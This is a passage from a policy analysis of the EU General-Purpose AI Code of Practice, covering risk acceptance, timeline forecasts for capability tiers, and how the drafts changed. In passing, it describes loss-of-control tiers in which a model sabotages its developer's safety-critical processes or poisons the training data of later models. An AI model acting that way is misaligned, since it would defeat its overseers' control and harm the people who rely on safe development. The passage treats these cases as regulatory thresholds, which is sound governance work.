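The next paragraph of the measure goes further. It applies if the risks are not acceptable, but also if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that they soon will not be. In either case the signatory must take appropriate measures to ensure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable" before it proceeds. The text names three kinds of action:

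- holding back the model, by not releasing it, restricting access through licences or usage rules, or withdrawing or recalling it, as necessary;
- adding safety or security safeguards;
- identifying and analysing the risks again and making a new decision on whether they are acceptable.

Everything under the first kind concerns the market. The list does not mention pausing a training run or ending employees' access to an unreleased model, though the opening prohibition covers development and use as well. METR's template is clearer because it has the company promise not to proceed with development, release or use if the risks are unacceptable "or may soon be", until it has added enough safeguards.

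Measure 4.2's wording about the near future could turn a forecast into a duty to act. Suppose the invented company is still training Model A and estimates in its Framework that the planned training will raise the score from 3 hours to 4 within two months. With the margin, that would put the model in Tier 2, and the engineers need four months to build the safeguards the Framework requires for that tier. The risk is acceptable today, but by the company's own figures it will stop being acceptable in two months. Measure 4.2 then requires the company to act now, for example by building the safeguards before it continues training.

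The estimate alone would not create this duty. The company could forecast the same rise and carry on if the Tier 2 safeguards were already working and met the 5% limit.

Some safeguards are useful only if they are in place before a model gains the relevant capability. In METR's template, the company must secure its models against theft by most malicious attackers before it develops one that reaches the cyber tier, because a thief who copies the parameters can ignore any filter the company adds later. To meet this requirement, the company has to predict, before or during training, whether a model will reach that tier.

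However, this clause does not cover everything the forecasts do. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), the signatory estimates when it will have "a model" above its highest tier so far, which may be one it has not started building. The clause in Measure 4.2 is about the risks from "the model" under assessment. If the higher score would come from further training of Model A, both provisions concern the same model. If it would come from an entirely new pre-training run, the clause arguably has nothing to apply to until the company starts that run. On that reading, the company would not have to deal with the forecast until the run starts, though it could have been planning the run for months.

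"Soon" and "reasonably foreseeable" are also vague, and the chapter's glossary defines neither. A company that puts the chance of passing a tier at 20% within three months and 60% within a year could argue that passing it is not yet reasonably foreseeable. The AI Office could answer that a 20% chance is enough when the tier describes large-scale cyberattacks. The chapter's wording supports the AI Office to some extent, because signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose and to recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where the science is incomplete.

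A company would find it difficult to claim surprise, because the AI Office would have a written account of what the company expected. Besides the timeline estimate in the Framework, the Model Report must describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capability. Under the recitals, such information is subject to change, so a company that changes its plans has not broken a promise. But a company that estimated two months and then did nothing would have a weak defence. This also gives companies a reason to make their estimates late or vague.

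### Who decides what is acceptable

In the example, the company itself chose the eight-hour threshold, the margin and the 5% limit. A competitor could start Tier 2 at twenty hours and release Model B with Tier 1 safeguards, and neither company would clearly violate the text of Measure 4.1. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that providers judge their risks by "their own pre-determined acceptance criteria".

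In other dangerous industries, companies do not decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code during its drafting, compares it with aviation in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single plane. The Code sets no such figure and does not require signatories to set one. Papadatos thinks regulators should move towards explicit thresholds, but he concedes that they would struggle to set them for every risk while AI risk management is so young.

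I think a common threshold would be harder to set for harm than for capability. Aviation regulators have decades of data on flights and component failures, but there is no comparable record for attacks carried out with AI. A common capability threshold would need much less evidence, and the second draft of the Code did include a common scale for tiers. But thresholds written into the Code could become outdated quickly. In the statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs suggested reviewing the chapter regularly, such as every two years, and a model can pass a tier much sooner than that. The AI Office could publish thresholds as guidance and revise them more often.

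The main defence of the Code's approach is that it makes companies commit early. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argued, while the Code was still in draft, that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. Papadatos adds that companies must decide this before they can know whether the limit will block a profitable model. This improves on earlier practice. CSET observed in 2025 that almost no company had defined acceptable risk thresholds, so companies could decide how much risk to tolerate when they decided whether to release a model.

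Companies can still adjust their risk tolerance before a release, so CSET goes too far when it concludes that predefined criteria "ensure" they cannot. A signatory may update its Framework whenever this is appropriate, without the AI Office's permission. It must record how and why it made the change, but it has five business days after approving the new version to give the AI Office access. The rule that a company must confirm its Framework two weeks before release does not clearly apply to later updates. The invented company could raise the Tier 2 threshold from eight hours to ten on a Monday and release Model B on Tuesday with Tier 1 safeguards, and the AI Office might not receive the new Framework until the following Monday.

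Changing the margin would be even easier. If the company multiplied Model B's score by 1.9 instead of 2.1, the result would be 7.6 hours and the model would stay in Tier 1. The Code explicitly calls for details of the margin only in the Model Report, which the company completes after it has seen the scores. A company could bind itself by putting the factors, or the method for calculating them, in its Framework.

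Setting tiers in advance therefore makes a late change visible and awkward to explain, but doesn't prevent it. How awkward it is depends on the AI Office, which receives all the Frameworks and can see when one company's threshold is far higher than the others'. The AI Office can also point out that the Code requires a "state-of-the-art" Framework, which arguably means a signatory should keep up with stricter competitors.

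Some safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses that let a company consider deploying an unsafe model if its competitors have begun to do so. Signatories discussed these clauses with the AI Office on 17 July 2026 at a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, a forum on how to apply the Code. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the AI Office said companies could invoke the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards on evidence and procedure. The AI Office published its account of the meeting on 3 August, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026).

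Measure 4.2 makes no exception for what competitors do. A marginal-risk clause can fit the Code only as part of the acceptance criteria, on the argument that a model adds little to a danger others have already created. The AI Office restricted that argument but did not reject it. If a company has such a clause, the risk it may accept depends partly on its least cautious competitor.

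## Estimating when a future model will pass the highest tier reached

Measure 1.1(2)(c) also requires the Framework to include timeline estimates for future models. A signatory must give an estimate, with a justification, for every systemic risk that has tiers.

The second draft of the Code had a measure on forecasting, but the final text covers the subject in three sentences that leave several things unclear. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a method for filling such gaps, although it covers a different commitment in the chapter, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The Commission interprets that commitment by its ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose. It also considers effet utile, the EU law principle of preferring the interpretation that gives a rule practical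 effect.

### Which risks and which tier

Because tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks, a signatory must make at least four estimates. One overall date for "dangerous capabilities" would not be enough. If a signatory also uses tiers for another risk, it must make a fifth estimate.

The number of estimates required is less clear when a company uses more than one set of tiers for the same risk, as METR's template does for loss of control. One tier starts when a model succeeds half the time at machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or can more than double the speed of researchers' work. Another starts when a model could sabotage safety-critical processes inside the company that built it. METR separates them because a model's ability to sabotage may differ from its ability to automate research. Neither tier is above the other, so a company whose model had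 reached only the research tier would have no single highest tier for loss of control. Read literally, the measure requires one estimate per risk, and the company could choose whichever set gave the more comfortable date. A separate estimate for each set fits the measure's purpose better, because the company has different safeguards to prepare for each.

The estimate starts from the highest tier reached by any of the company's "existing models". Nothing limits this phrase to models on the market, and a Framework must also take into account models the company is developing or using. If a company's best public model is in Tier 1 and a model it keeps in-house has reached Tier 2, the company should therefore estimate when a future model will reach Tier 3. It could avoid this only by relying on the strict reading of the AI Act, under which an unreleased model is not a "model".

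The word "exceeds" must mean that a model enters the next tier, so the measure is the time until that happens. If Tier 1 starts at one-hour hacking tasks and Tier 2 at eight-hour tasks, a model that manages five-hour tasks is already well above the Tier 1 threshold, and estimating when the company will exceed that threshold would be pointless.

A harder case is a model that is in a tier only because of the safety margin. Model B in the earlier example managed four-hour tasks, and the company treated it as Tier 2 after multiplying its score by 2.1. If Model B has "reached" Tier 2, the company must forecast Tier 3, which starts at forty hours. If not, it must forecast Tier 2, even though it already needs Tier 2 safeguards. Samwald and colleagues use the same word in the preceding sub-point, which requires the Framework to describe the safeguards a company needs once a tier "is reached". The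 word should mean the same thing in both places, so a company that applies Tier 2 safeguards to Model B should forecast Tier 3. It should also apply the margin to the future models in its forecast, which makes the forecast date earlier.

### What a company can reasonably foresee

Signatories estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having such a model. The word "reasonably" suggests an objective standard. The estimate should match what a competent developer would expect if it knew what the company knows, including unreleased test results and plans for computing power, regardless of what executives tell investors.

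"Reasonably foreseeable" does not specify how likely the event has to be. A company could give the date by which it thinks a higher-tier model is more likely than not, or the earliest date at which such a model would not surprise it, and the two could be a year apart. Elsewhere in the chapter, the phrase covers things a company should be ready for even if they probably won't happen, such as the conditions under which its case for accepting a model's risks would fail. If it means the same here, a company that gives only its central estimate leaves out earlier dates that are also reasonably foreseeable.

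Some companies may not expect to pass another tier, perhaps because they have no plans for a larger model. They must still give an estimate for each risk with tiers. They could write that they expect no higher-tier model within three years and explain why, but the explanation would have to cover more than training, because better tools or longer reasoning can raise an existing model's score.

The company forecasts when it will "have" the model, whether or not it releases it, because some risks, such as theft of the parameters, begin as soon as the model exists. A forecast of the release date would be late by however long the company keeps the model in-house first. The forecast also concerns the company's own models. A competitor's model might pass an equivalent tier a year earlier, which would be good evidence that the level is within reach, but the company would still have to estimate how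 far behind it is.

### Ranges, distributions and reasons

An estimate may be a time range or a probability distribution. The word "may" leaves room for a single date, but a company that gave only "March 2028" would struggle to meet the separate duty to state its uncertainties. A range is better, but if a company writes "10 to 23 months" without a probability, the AI Office cannot tell whether the company is almost certain of the range or thinks there is an even chance of missing it. A distribution, or a few percentiles from one, avoids this problem.

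Companies may, but need not, also consider aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates they produce with other developers. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Signatory Taskforce has discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. Such a forecast would not replace a company's own estimate, because an industry-wide date does not show when that company will pass the highest tier it has reached.

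Signatories must give reasons for their estimate, including its "underlying assumptions and uncertainties". Under the chapter's glossary, the word "including" marks a required minimum. For a cyber estimate, the assumptions would at least have to include the current best score, how the company measured it, the expected rate of improvement and the evidence for that rate. A company that gave a careful distribution without reasons would breach the measure more clearly than one that gave a rough range and explained it. Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request, so the Office could probably ask for the calculations too.

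### Companies that have reached no tier

Read literally, the measure requires no estimate from a company whose models have not reached any tier, because there is no "highest tier already reached" to start from. This could affect a newcomer with no earlier models or an experienced developer that sets its first tier high. For example, a company with a single cyber tier that none of its models has reached would not have to make a cyber estimate, even though it may be about to reach a dangerous tier for the first time.

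The principle of effet utile supports the opposite reading, because the literal one removes the warning when the company has never had to build the safeguards. The better interpretation is that the company should estimate when a model will reach its first tier. A company can avoid the problem by defining a bottom tier that covers all its models. The AI Office could also settle the point, since signatories agree to interpret the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance on the AI Act.

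### Keeping the estimate current

The Code sets no separate schedule for updating the estimates. They fall under Measure 1.3, which requires a signatory to keep its Framework up to date and review it annually, or sooner if the signatory has reasonable grounds to doubt the Framework.

One example of such grounds is that a model has developed, or is likely to develop, materially changed capabilities. This would fit a company that shortens its estimate from two years to six months because of progress on an existing model. It would fit less well if the company shortened the estimate because it planned an entirely new model, but the company would still have a general duty to keep the Framework's information up to date. An estimate also goes out of date when a model passes the tier in question, because the company then has to forecast the next tier up.

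As companies update their Frameworks, the AI Office will collect a series of dated estimates from each and can compare the estimates with what happened. The measure does not require a company to make that comparison itself, report how far off its last estimate was, or widen the next one if the last was badly wrong.

### Information that feeds the estimate

After release, users may learn more about a model's abilities than the company's testers did. Under Measure 3.5, signatories monitor released models mainly to check whether the risks are still acceptable, but they must also use "best efforts" to gather information for their timeline estimates. A company must therefore make a serious attempt, but does not breach the measure merely by learning little.

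If a company's tests show that its best model can handle three-hour hacking tasks, and an outside researcher then gets the model to do five-hour tasks with better software, the company should start its next forecast from five hours. The monitoring methods Samwald and colleagues suggest include public leaderboards, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use the model. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one. Results from the less protected version are especially useful for forecasting because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of it.

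The AI Office has encouraged this kind of monitoring. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Office explained how information on real-world use can complement pre-release tests. Digital Magazin adds that such data can inform several steps of the risk assessment. But monitoring covers only models on the market. A newcomer has no such models, and an established company may not yet have released its model closest to the next tier.

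To estimate how fast models will improve, a company needs information about the industry as well as its own models. Measure 3.1 lists ways to gather it, including expert panels, studies of competitors' models, and forecasts of compute use, data availability, energy use and algorithmic efficiency, which determines how much computing a given level of performance takes. No single method is compulsory, but each could support or undermine an assumption in the estimate. For example, a company that expects its computing budget to stop growing should not simply assume that its models will keep improving at the old rate.

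Other provisions look ahead alongside the estimate and cover different periods:

| Provision | What the company considers | Period covered | When the AI Office sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1(2)(c) | When it will have a model above the highest tier reached, for each risk with tiers | No limit | With the Framework |
| Measure 1.3 | Whether the Framework suits the way it expects to develop, release and use its models | 12 months | Only through a Framework update |
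| Measure 7.3(4) | How it will develop the model, and how later models may differ | Six months for development plans | With the Model Report |
| Measure 7.5 | Discoveries that materially change the risk landscape | None stated | With the Model Report, or the interim report if there is one |

Measure 7.3(4) requires the Model Report to include a six-month outlook, which must mention any use of other AI models to develop the model further and any new safeguards the company intends to add. The outlook must also describe how "more advanced models" may differ from the company's current ones. The AI Office can therefore check it against the timeline estimate in the company's Framework. If the Framework puts the next cyber tier 18 months away, but the Model Report describes a much stronger hacking model in preparation, one of the two documents is probably out of date.

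Measure 7.5 deals with discoveries that could change the rate of progress. One example in the Code is a new scaling law, a systematic relationship between a model's performance and something a developer can vary, such as the amount of computing or data. Suppose a company found that giving a model more time to reason improved its hacking scores as reliably as extra training did. The company's models could then improve between training runs, and an estimate based on the spacing of those runs would predict too late a date. The Code's other examples include architectures that make models materially more capable or efficient, and techniques that make it easier to train one model across many sites.

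A discovery of this kind by one company is also relevant to other companies' estimates. The AI Office receives all signatories' Model Reports and could notice this, but the Act requires it to keep the information confidential. It also usually learns of the discovery only when the company releases a model. If the company uses the permitted delay for its full Model Report, the Office receives the Measure 7.5 information at release but may not get the six-month outlook until the full report arrives.

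### A worked estimate

A hypothetical company has set its next cyber tier at 80% success on hacking tasks that take a human expert 20 hours. Its best model achieves 80% on tasks that take an expert 3 hours. The company assumes that this task length doubles at a steady rate as its models improve.

Going from 3 hours to 20 is an increase by a factor of 6.7. Three doublings would take the score from 3 to 6, 12 and then 24 hours, which is slightly too far, so the exact number is a little under three:

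log₂(20 ÷ 3) ≈ 2.7 doublings

The company multiplies the number of doublings needed by its doubling time. The trend reaches 20 hours after about 11 months if the doubling time is four months, or about 22 months if it is eight. Both doubling times are illustrative assumptions.

The success rate has to be the same on both sides of the calculation. Models can usually do longer tasks at lower success rates, so this model might manage 15-hour tasks at 50% success. If the company put 15 hours into the formula by mistake, it would conclude that the tier was less than two months away at the faster rate.

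Changes to the starting score move the answer as follows:

| What changes | Score to start from | Doublings left | Months at a 4-month doubling time | Months at an 8-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 hours | 2.7 | 11 | 22 |
| Better tools raise the score by half | 4.5 hours | 2.2 | 9 | 17 |
| Test answers had leaked into the training data; the true score is lower | 2 hours | 3.3 | 13 | 27 |
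| Testers had not drawn out everything the model can do | 5 hours | 2.0 | 8 | 16 |
| The company applies a safety margin of 2.1 | 6.3 hours | 1.7 | 7 | 13 |

Better tools require no new training, so if other software around the model raised its score by a factor of 6.7, the company's existing model would enter the tier immediately. A leaked test would make the estimated date later, but a company should be cautious about relying on this, because its tests may have several flaws at once.

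The company's models will improve in jumps rather than smoothly along the trend. Suppose it finishes a major model every six months and its scores double every four months. The model finished in month 6 should manage 8.5-hour tasks and the one finished in month 12 should manage 24-hour tasks, so the company would reach the tier in month 12. But if a new training method made the month-6 model 2.5 times better than the trend predicts, it would manage 21-hour tasks, and the company would reach the tier in month 6.

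The doubling time may also change. If it were eight months for the first half-year and then fell to four, perhaps because AI tools had sped up the company's research, the trend would reach 20 hours after 14 months instead of 22.

At the faster rate, the company could pass the tier before its next compulsory annual review of the Framework. An estimate made on the day of one review would put the date for passing the tier 11 months later, a month before the next review. The company would therefore have to update its estimate between reviews to keep it current.

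### How METR's template presents the estimate

METR revised its example framework in November 2025. The section on timelines is meant to help the company put safeguards in place in time. For each risk, the company has to fill in the probability that it will develop, within a certain number of months, a model above the highest tier reached, along with the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the justification, the assumptions and the sources of uncertainty. METR uses cyber offence as the example and gives no figures.

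The hypothetical company could fill in these blanks from its calculation. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its doubling time is shorter than four months and a 10% chance that it is longer than eight. It also thinks there is a 10% chance that the true current score is below 2 hours and a 10% chance that it is above 4.5. If the two errors are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the time until a model passes the tier has a 10th percentile of about 10 months, a median of 15 and a 90th percentile of 23. The chance of passing the tier within a year is a little over 20%.

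Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the doubling time. If the company knew its model's score exactly, the range would still be 11 to 22 months, so better evidence on the rate of progress would improve its estimate more than a more precise test of the current model. The calculation assumes steady progress, so the company would have to list sudden jumps separately as a source of uncertainty or widen the distribution to include them.

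The November version also clarifies which tier is meant. In August, METR referred to models exceeding the company's "current highest risk tier", which could mean the highest tier the company had defined, whether or not any model had reached it. The revised text follows the Code and refers to the highest tier reached by any existing model. METR states that it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

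The August version also uses forecasts outside the timelines section. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company compares the model with its tiers based on current capabilities and "projected trajectory". Its evaluation team also receives information on whether a new model's capabilities match what trends and scaling laws predicted. The Code does not explicitly require companies to compare capabilities with predictions, but a company that did so would learn early if its assumed doubling time was wrong.

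### What the estimate can and cannot do

An estimate is mainly useful for showing when work on safeguards has to begin. The Framework already describes the safeguards a company would need at each tier, and the estimate indicates when it would need them. Suppose the hypothetical company needs nine months to strengthen its security, has to finish before it trains a model that reaches the tier, and takes three months to train one. If the model will be ready in 11 months, training starts in month 8, and work on security should have begun a month ago. If the model will be ready in 22 months, the company has about ten months before that work has to begin.

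The measure also leaves the company to decide which part of the distribution to plan for. If it plans for the median, even a perfectly calibrated forecast leaves a 50% chance that the model will arrive before the safeguards. If it plans for the 10th percentile, the chance falls to 10%, but the company will usually pay for safeguards earlier than it needs them.

The estimate also affects security planning. Measure 6.1 requires a signatory to decide which attackers it will protect its models against, taking into account "at least the current and expected capabilities" of those models. A company that estimates in its Framework that its models will reach the next cyber tier in 11 months would find it hard to defend a security plan designed only for its current model. Measure 6.2 would still allow it to add security safeguards in stages as capabilities grow.

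The AI Office can also use the estimates to decide which risks to examine first. If most signatories expect to pass their next biological tier within a year and their next manipulation tier much later, the Office will need biological evaluation methods sooner. But it cannot rank companies by their dates alone, because each company sets its own thresholds and an earlier date may only reflect a lower threshold.

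An estimate does not have to identify the model that will pass the tier. A company could report a median of 15 months without disclosing whether it expects its next release or the one after to pass the tier, how much computing power it will use, or when training will start. Some of this information may appear in the Model Report's six-month outlook.

Measure 1.1(2)(c) sets no date or probability at which a company must pause a training run, slow down or start building safeguards. A company that expects to pass a tier next month has the same duties under this measure as one that expects to pass it in five years. Any duty to act comes from other provisions, mainly the clause in Measure 4.2 on risks that will foreseeably soon become unacceptable.

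A wrong estimate is not by itself a breach. A company that estimated two years and passed the tier in six months could still have complied if its reasoning was sound when it wrote the estimate. Its position would be much weaker if it had already found a faster way to train its models and left that out of its assumptions.

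## How the provisions changed from the first draft to the final text

The first draft of the Code already contained a duty to forecast and a duty to test models during training. The drafters rewrote both in every later version. The first draft was published on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the second on 19 December 2024, the third on 11 March 2025 and the final text on 10 July 2025.

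The text became shorter as it was revised. The second draft, published in December 2024, had 19 commitments for companies whose models carry systemic risk. The European Commission counted 16 in the third draft, and the final Safety and Security chapter has ten. The shorter text did not always lighten companies' duties, because the drafters merged some commitments and moved other material into recitals and appendices. The final text requires companies to estimate fewer dates in their forecasts than the second draft did, but to give better reasons for each.

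### How much is known about the reasons

The drafters explained many of their changes in boxes inside the drafts. The boxes in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) are mostly brief, while those in the third draft explain the changes almost measure by measure. The final text has no such boxes, so readers must mostly infer the reasons for changes made between March and July 2025.

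Respondents' views on individual measures are also hard to trace, because the AI Office promised to keep responses confidential in its survey form for the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Participants had two weeks to reply. They could rate each measure on a four-point scale, from removing it "in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be", and suggest a performance indicator for it. The form allowed 2,000 characters per answer on transparency and copyright but only 500, or about 80 words, on systemic risk, though respondents could attach a separate document.

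The trade body ACT (2024) published its survey response, and other respondents posted comments publicly. The drafters' boxes refer only to "stakeholders", "some respondents" or "providers", so readers can see which arguments persuaded the drafters but not who made them.

### Which dates a company had to estimate

Sub-Measure 9.4 of the first draft required a company to give "best effort estimates of timelines" for developing a model that would trigger its systemic risk indicators. The company would choose these indicators itself, as signs that a model had a dangerous capability, a dangerous tendency or some other feature that could lead to large-scale harm. A company might therefore have had to estimate when one of its models would start to deceive people, which is much harder to predict than a test score. The draft did not require companies to justify their estimates or state how uncertain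 they were.

Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, warned in *EU AI Act: Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments* that heavy spending on some categories of risk would leave too little for risks with better recent evidence behind them. It recommended reconsidering the whole approach and prioritizing the parts of the draft that encouraged transparency and collaboration based on evidence. The drafters did not do this, and the second draft, published five weeks after the first, contained a longer forecasting measure.

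Measure 4.4 of the second draft replaced the indicators with risk tiers. Signatories had to estimate when they would develop a model that reached each tier they had not yet reached, and state their uncertainty. They could give ranges or probability distributions instead of dates. The Framework also had to describe "intermediary milestones", such as changes in a quantitative indicator, that the Signatory expected before a model reached the tier. A performance indicator, KPI 4.4.1, measured the percentage of unreached tiers that had an estimate, with a target of 100%.

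| Text | Provision | What the company estimates | What else it must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Sub-Measure 9.4 | When it will develop a model that "triggers the systemic risk indicators" | Nothing |
| Second draft | Measure 4.4 | When it will develop a model that reaches "each risk tier" not yet reached | Its uncertainty and the "intermediary milestones" it expects |
| Third draft | Measure II.1.3 | When it will have "first developed" a model with the capabilities on which a tier depends | Assumptions, justifications, and uncertainties with the reasons for them; figures "where possible" |
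| Final text | Measure 1.1(2)(c) | When it can "reasonably foresee" having a model above the highest tier that any existing model has reached | Justification, including "underlying assumptions and uncertainties" |

The move from indicators to tiers mainly clarified the duty. The drafters wrote that they wanted to bring together requirements from different parts of the Code and clarify the role of tiers. The change also made the estimates more useful, because a company already had to plan safeguards for each tier.

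The third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, limited forecasts to tiers that depend on specific capabilities. The drafters said they made this change because respondents had told them that outcomes, such as widespread economic damage, are harder to predict than capabilities. This is a fair point, because the damage from a model that can hack depends on who uses it and how well their targets defend themselves, and a company cannot work out either from its own tests.

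The limit also excluded some important tiers. The third draft contained two sample tiers. The cyber tier started when a model could completely automate attacks at the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, so a company would have had to forecast it. The tier for loss of control started when a model sabotaged the development of later models, for example by poisoning their training data. That describes behaviour rather than a capability, so a company arguably would not have had to forecast it. The final text closed this gap by requiring companies to define every tier in terms of capabilities.

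The largest cut came in the final text, where Measure 1.1(2)(c) covers only the next tier for each risk. The second draft covered every tier a company had defined but not reached, and the third covered all of those that depended on capabilities. In the earlier example, a company's cyber tiers started at tasks of 1, 8 and 40 hours, and Model A could do 3-hour tasks. If Model A is the company's best model, the second draft would have required estimates for both Tier 2 and Tier 3, leaving the safety margin aside. If the company's scores double every four months, those tiers are about 6 and 15 months away. The final text requires only the Tier 2 estimate.

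That matters because some safeguards take a long time to build. The third draft noted that security measures could take up to a year to implement. If the company needs a year to build its security for Tier 3, it has to start in month 3. But the Code does not require it to estimate a date for Tier 3 until it reaches Tier 2 in month 6, when only nine months remain. A careful company would look further ahead than the Code requires, but the change weakened the duty.

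The drafters published no reason for the change, but two arguments for it may have influenced them. The older rule required another forecast for every extra tier a company defined, so a company with a single tier per risk would have had the least work and the least informative Framework. Estimates for distant tiers are also very uncertain. If the doubling time in the example were eight months instead of four, the estimate for Tier 3 would move from 15 months to 30.

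The third draft had already dropped the intermediary milestones, also without explanation. They would have let people check a forecast before a model reached the tier. The company in the example could have written that it expected a score of 5 hours in month 3, on the way to 8 hours in month 6. If a model reached 5 hours in month 1, the company and the AI Office would have known that the estimate for Tier 2 was probably too late.

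The third draft kept a weaker version of this idea. Under Measure II.4.1, companies had to use best efforts to express the main risks through indicators that tracked progress towards the tiers, and to consider having at least one indicator for each tier. They did not have to predict when the indicators would change. The final measure on timelines requires no milestones at all. This weakened the duty, because without milestones the first clear evidence that an estimate was wrong may be a model that has already passed the tier.

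In other respects the final text requires more of companies than the earlier drafts did. A company could have satisfied Measure 4.4 with a table of date ranges, but from the third draft onwards it also had to give its assumptions and justify the estimate. The third draft required an estimate if none of a company's models "already available on the market" had the relevant capabilities. Read literally, a company that had such a model only in-house would have had to estimate when it would reach capabilities it already had. The final text corrects this by counting all existing models, so that company moves on to the next tier.

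The final measure omits two phrases from the third draft. The first required "best efforts and state-of-the-art methods". Removing it mostly shortened the text, because the whole Framework must be state of the art anyway. The second required figures "where possible". Ranges and probability distributions are now optional, which gives companies more room to be vague.

The third draft also suggested combining forecasts, though only as possible material for a recital. It described this as flexibility to do the forecasting "in an aggregated manner across Signatories using industry groups", which could have meant that a joint forecast might replace the individual ones. The final text clarified that companies may take aggregate forecasts into account but must still make their own estimates.

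Measure II.1.5 of the third draft had companies refine and validate their estimates over time, "such as by comparing them to historical trends or other similar estimates". The final text does not require this comparison. This is a loss, because a record of past errors is the best evidence of how far to trust the next forecast.

### Performance indicators

The AI Office had invited suggestions for performance indicators throughout its survey on the first draft. The second draft contained many such indicators, which the drafters all marked as "potential". Commitment 10, on collecting evidence, had 16. Some were demanding. One set a target that, in tests for the highest risk tiers, companies spend 75% as much engineering time on drawing out a model's abilities as on their largest project outside safety.

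In the third draft, the drafters removed every indicator. In the volume of commitments that the European Commission published, they told readers not to expect any in the final version and said that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. For several testing measures, they explained that the indicators were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target without achieving its purpose. For example, a company could have met the second draft's target of spending 10% of research hours on exploratory safety research by relabelling existing work.

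The drafters did not explain why they dropped KPI 4.4.1 in particular, but the reason may have been that companies could game it. The indicator was a percentage of the tiers each company defined for itself, so a company with two tiers could have met the target more easily than one with six. A vague estimate such as "after 2026" would also have counted as much as a careful probability distribution.

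The indicator added little because Measure 4.4 already required an estimate for every unreached tier, and the 100% target only restated that duty as a percentage. Removing the indicator did not weaken the duty, but the later decision to cover only the next tier did.

Some indicators could have lowered a standard. Measure 6.4 of the second draft required companies to reassess models in use at least every six months, but the indicator for evaluations relevant to lower risk tiers had a target of only 50%. A company that repeated half of those evaluations could have cited the target in its defence.

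The second draft encouraged companies to make their most important tests "forecast-ready", with a target of 10% of the evaluations they used as evidence. The third draft dropped this target but required companies, under Measure II.4.13, to use best efforts to adopt forecasting techniques in the tests most relevant to their highest tiers, such as comparing successive generations of models and running scaling-law experiments.

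The final text has no counterpart to this measure. Companies still have to justify their timeline estimates and gather relevant information after release, but they do not have to design any of their tests to support a forecast. This weakened the duty, because a company that never tests its models at several sizes has less evidence about how fast the next one will improve.

### A common scale for the tiers

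The first draft left open how companies should define their tiers, and asked participants what the tiers should be and whether a standard was already forming. The second draft aimed for tiers that were, "where possible", "clearly defined on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". Companies would follow best practice, international approaches and any guidance from the AI Office, including on what level of risk was unacceptable.

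However, the same measure allowed companies to define tiers by capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, or the scale and type of use. If one company's tier starts at a certain score on a hacking test and another's at an expected loss of €1 billion, nobody can place the two tiers on one scale. The drafters removed the aim in the third draft and gave this contradiction as their reason.

The drafters could instead have resolved the contradiction by limiting how companies may define a tier. The final text partly does this by requiring every definition to include capabilities. A common scale would therefore have been more practical in July 2025 than in December 2024, but the drafters did not restore it.

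Removing the aim of a common scale weakened the Code, although the words "where possible" had always limited that aim and no such scale existed for companies to adopt. A common scale could have let the AI Office directly compare two companies' forecasts for the same tier. The AI Office also lost a sentence it could have cited when asking companies to move towards shared thresholds.

The final text also changed which tiers are compulsory. In the second and third drafts, a company needed at least one tier at which the risk would be unacceptable, particularly without safeguards. In the final text, it needs at least one tier that its model has not reached. This makes the forecasts less informative. Under the second draft, each company would have had to estimate when its models would reach the level it considered unacceptable. Now the next tier may be only slightly above the model's current level,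 and the company need not forecast anything beyond that tier.

The final text also requires tiers for fewer risks. In the second draft, a company had to set tiers for every risk it identified, including large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft made tiers optional for risks outside a selected list, because respondents had said that tiers were not appropriate for all risks. The final list omits discrimination. Capability tiers suit that risk poorly, so this change is easier to defend than the others.

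The first draft treated the automation of AI research as a separate risk. The second draft listed it under loss of human oversight, as one of the capabilities that could lead to that risk. This helps explain why a company that follows METR's template, which has two sets of tiers for loss of control, is not clearly required to estimate research automation separately.

The safety margin requirement also became less specific. The second draft required a "considerable" margin. The third required a "sufficiently wide" one, which companies had to express in figures where possible. The final text requires only an "appropriate" one. In the third draft, the drafters described safety margins as "still a developing practice", which may explain why they avoided a more exact requirement.

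### Checks before and during training

The drafts also differ in when companies had to assess a model, as this comparison of the main stages shows.

| Stage | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.1: update the Framework as necessary and have evaluators ready | 6.1: have the Framework and the evaluations ready before the final training run | II.2.1: start assessing while planning; Framework due within four weeks of notification | Commitment 1: Framework due four weeks after notification or two weeks before release, whichever is earlier |
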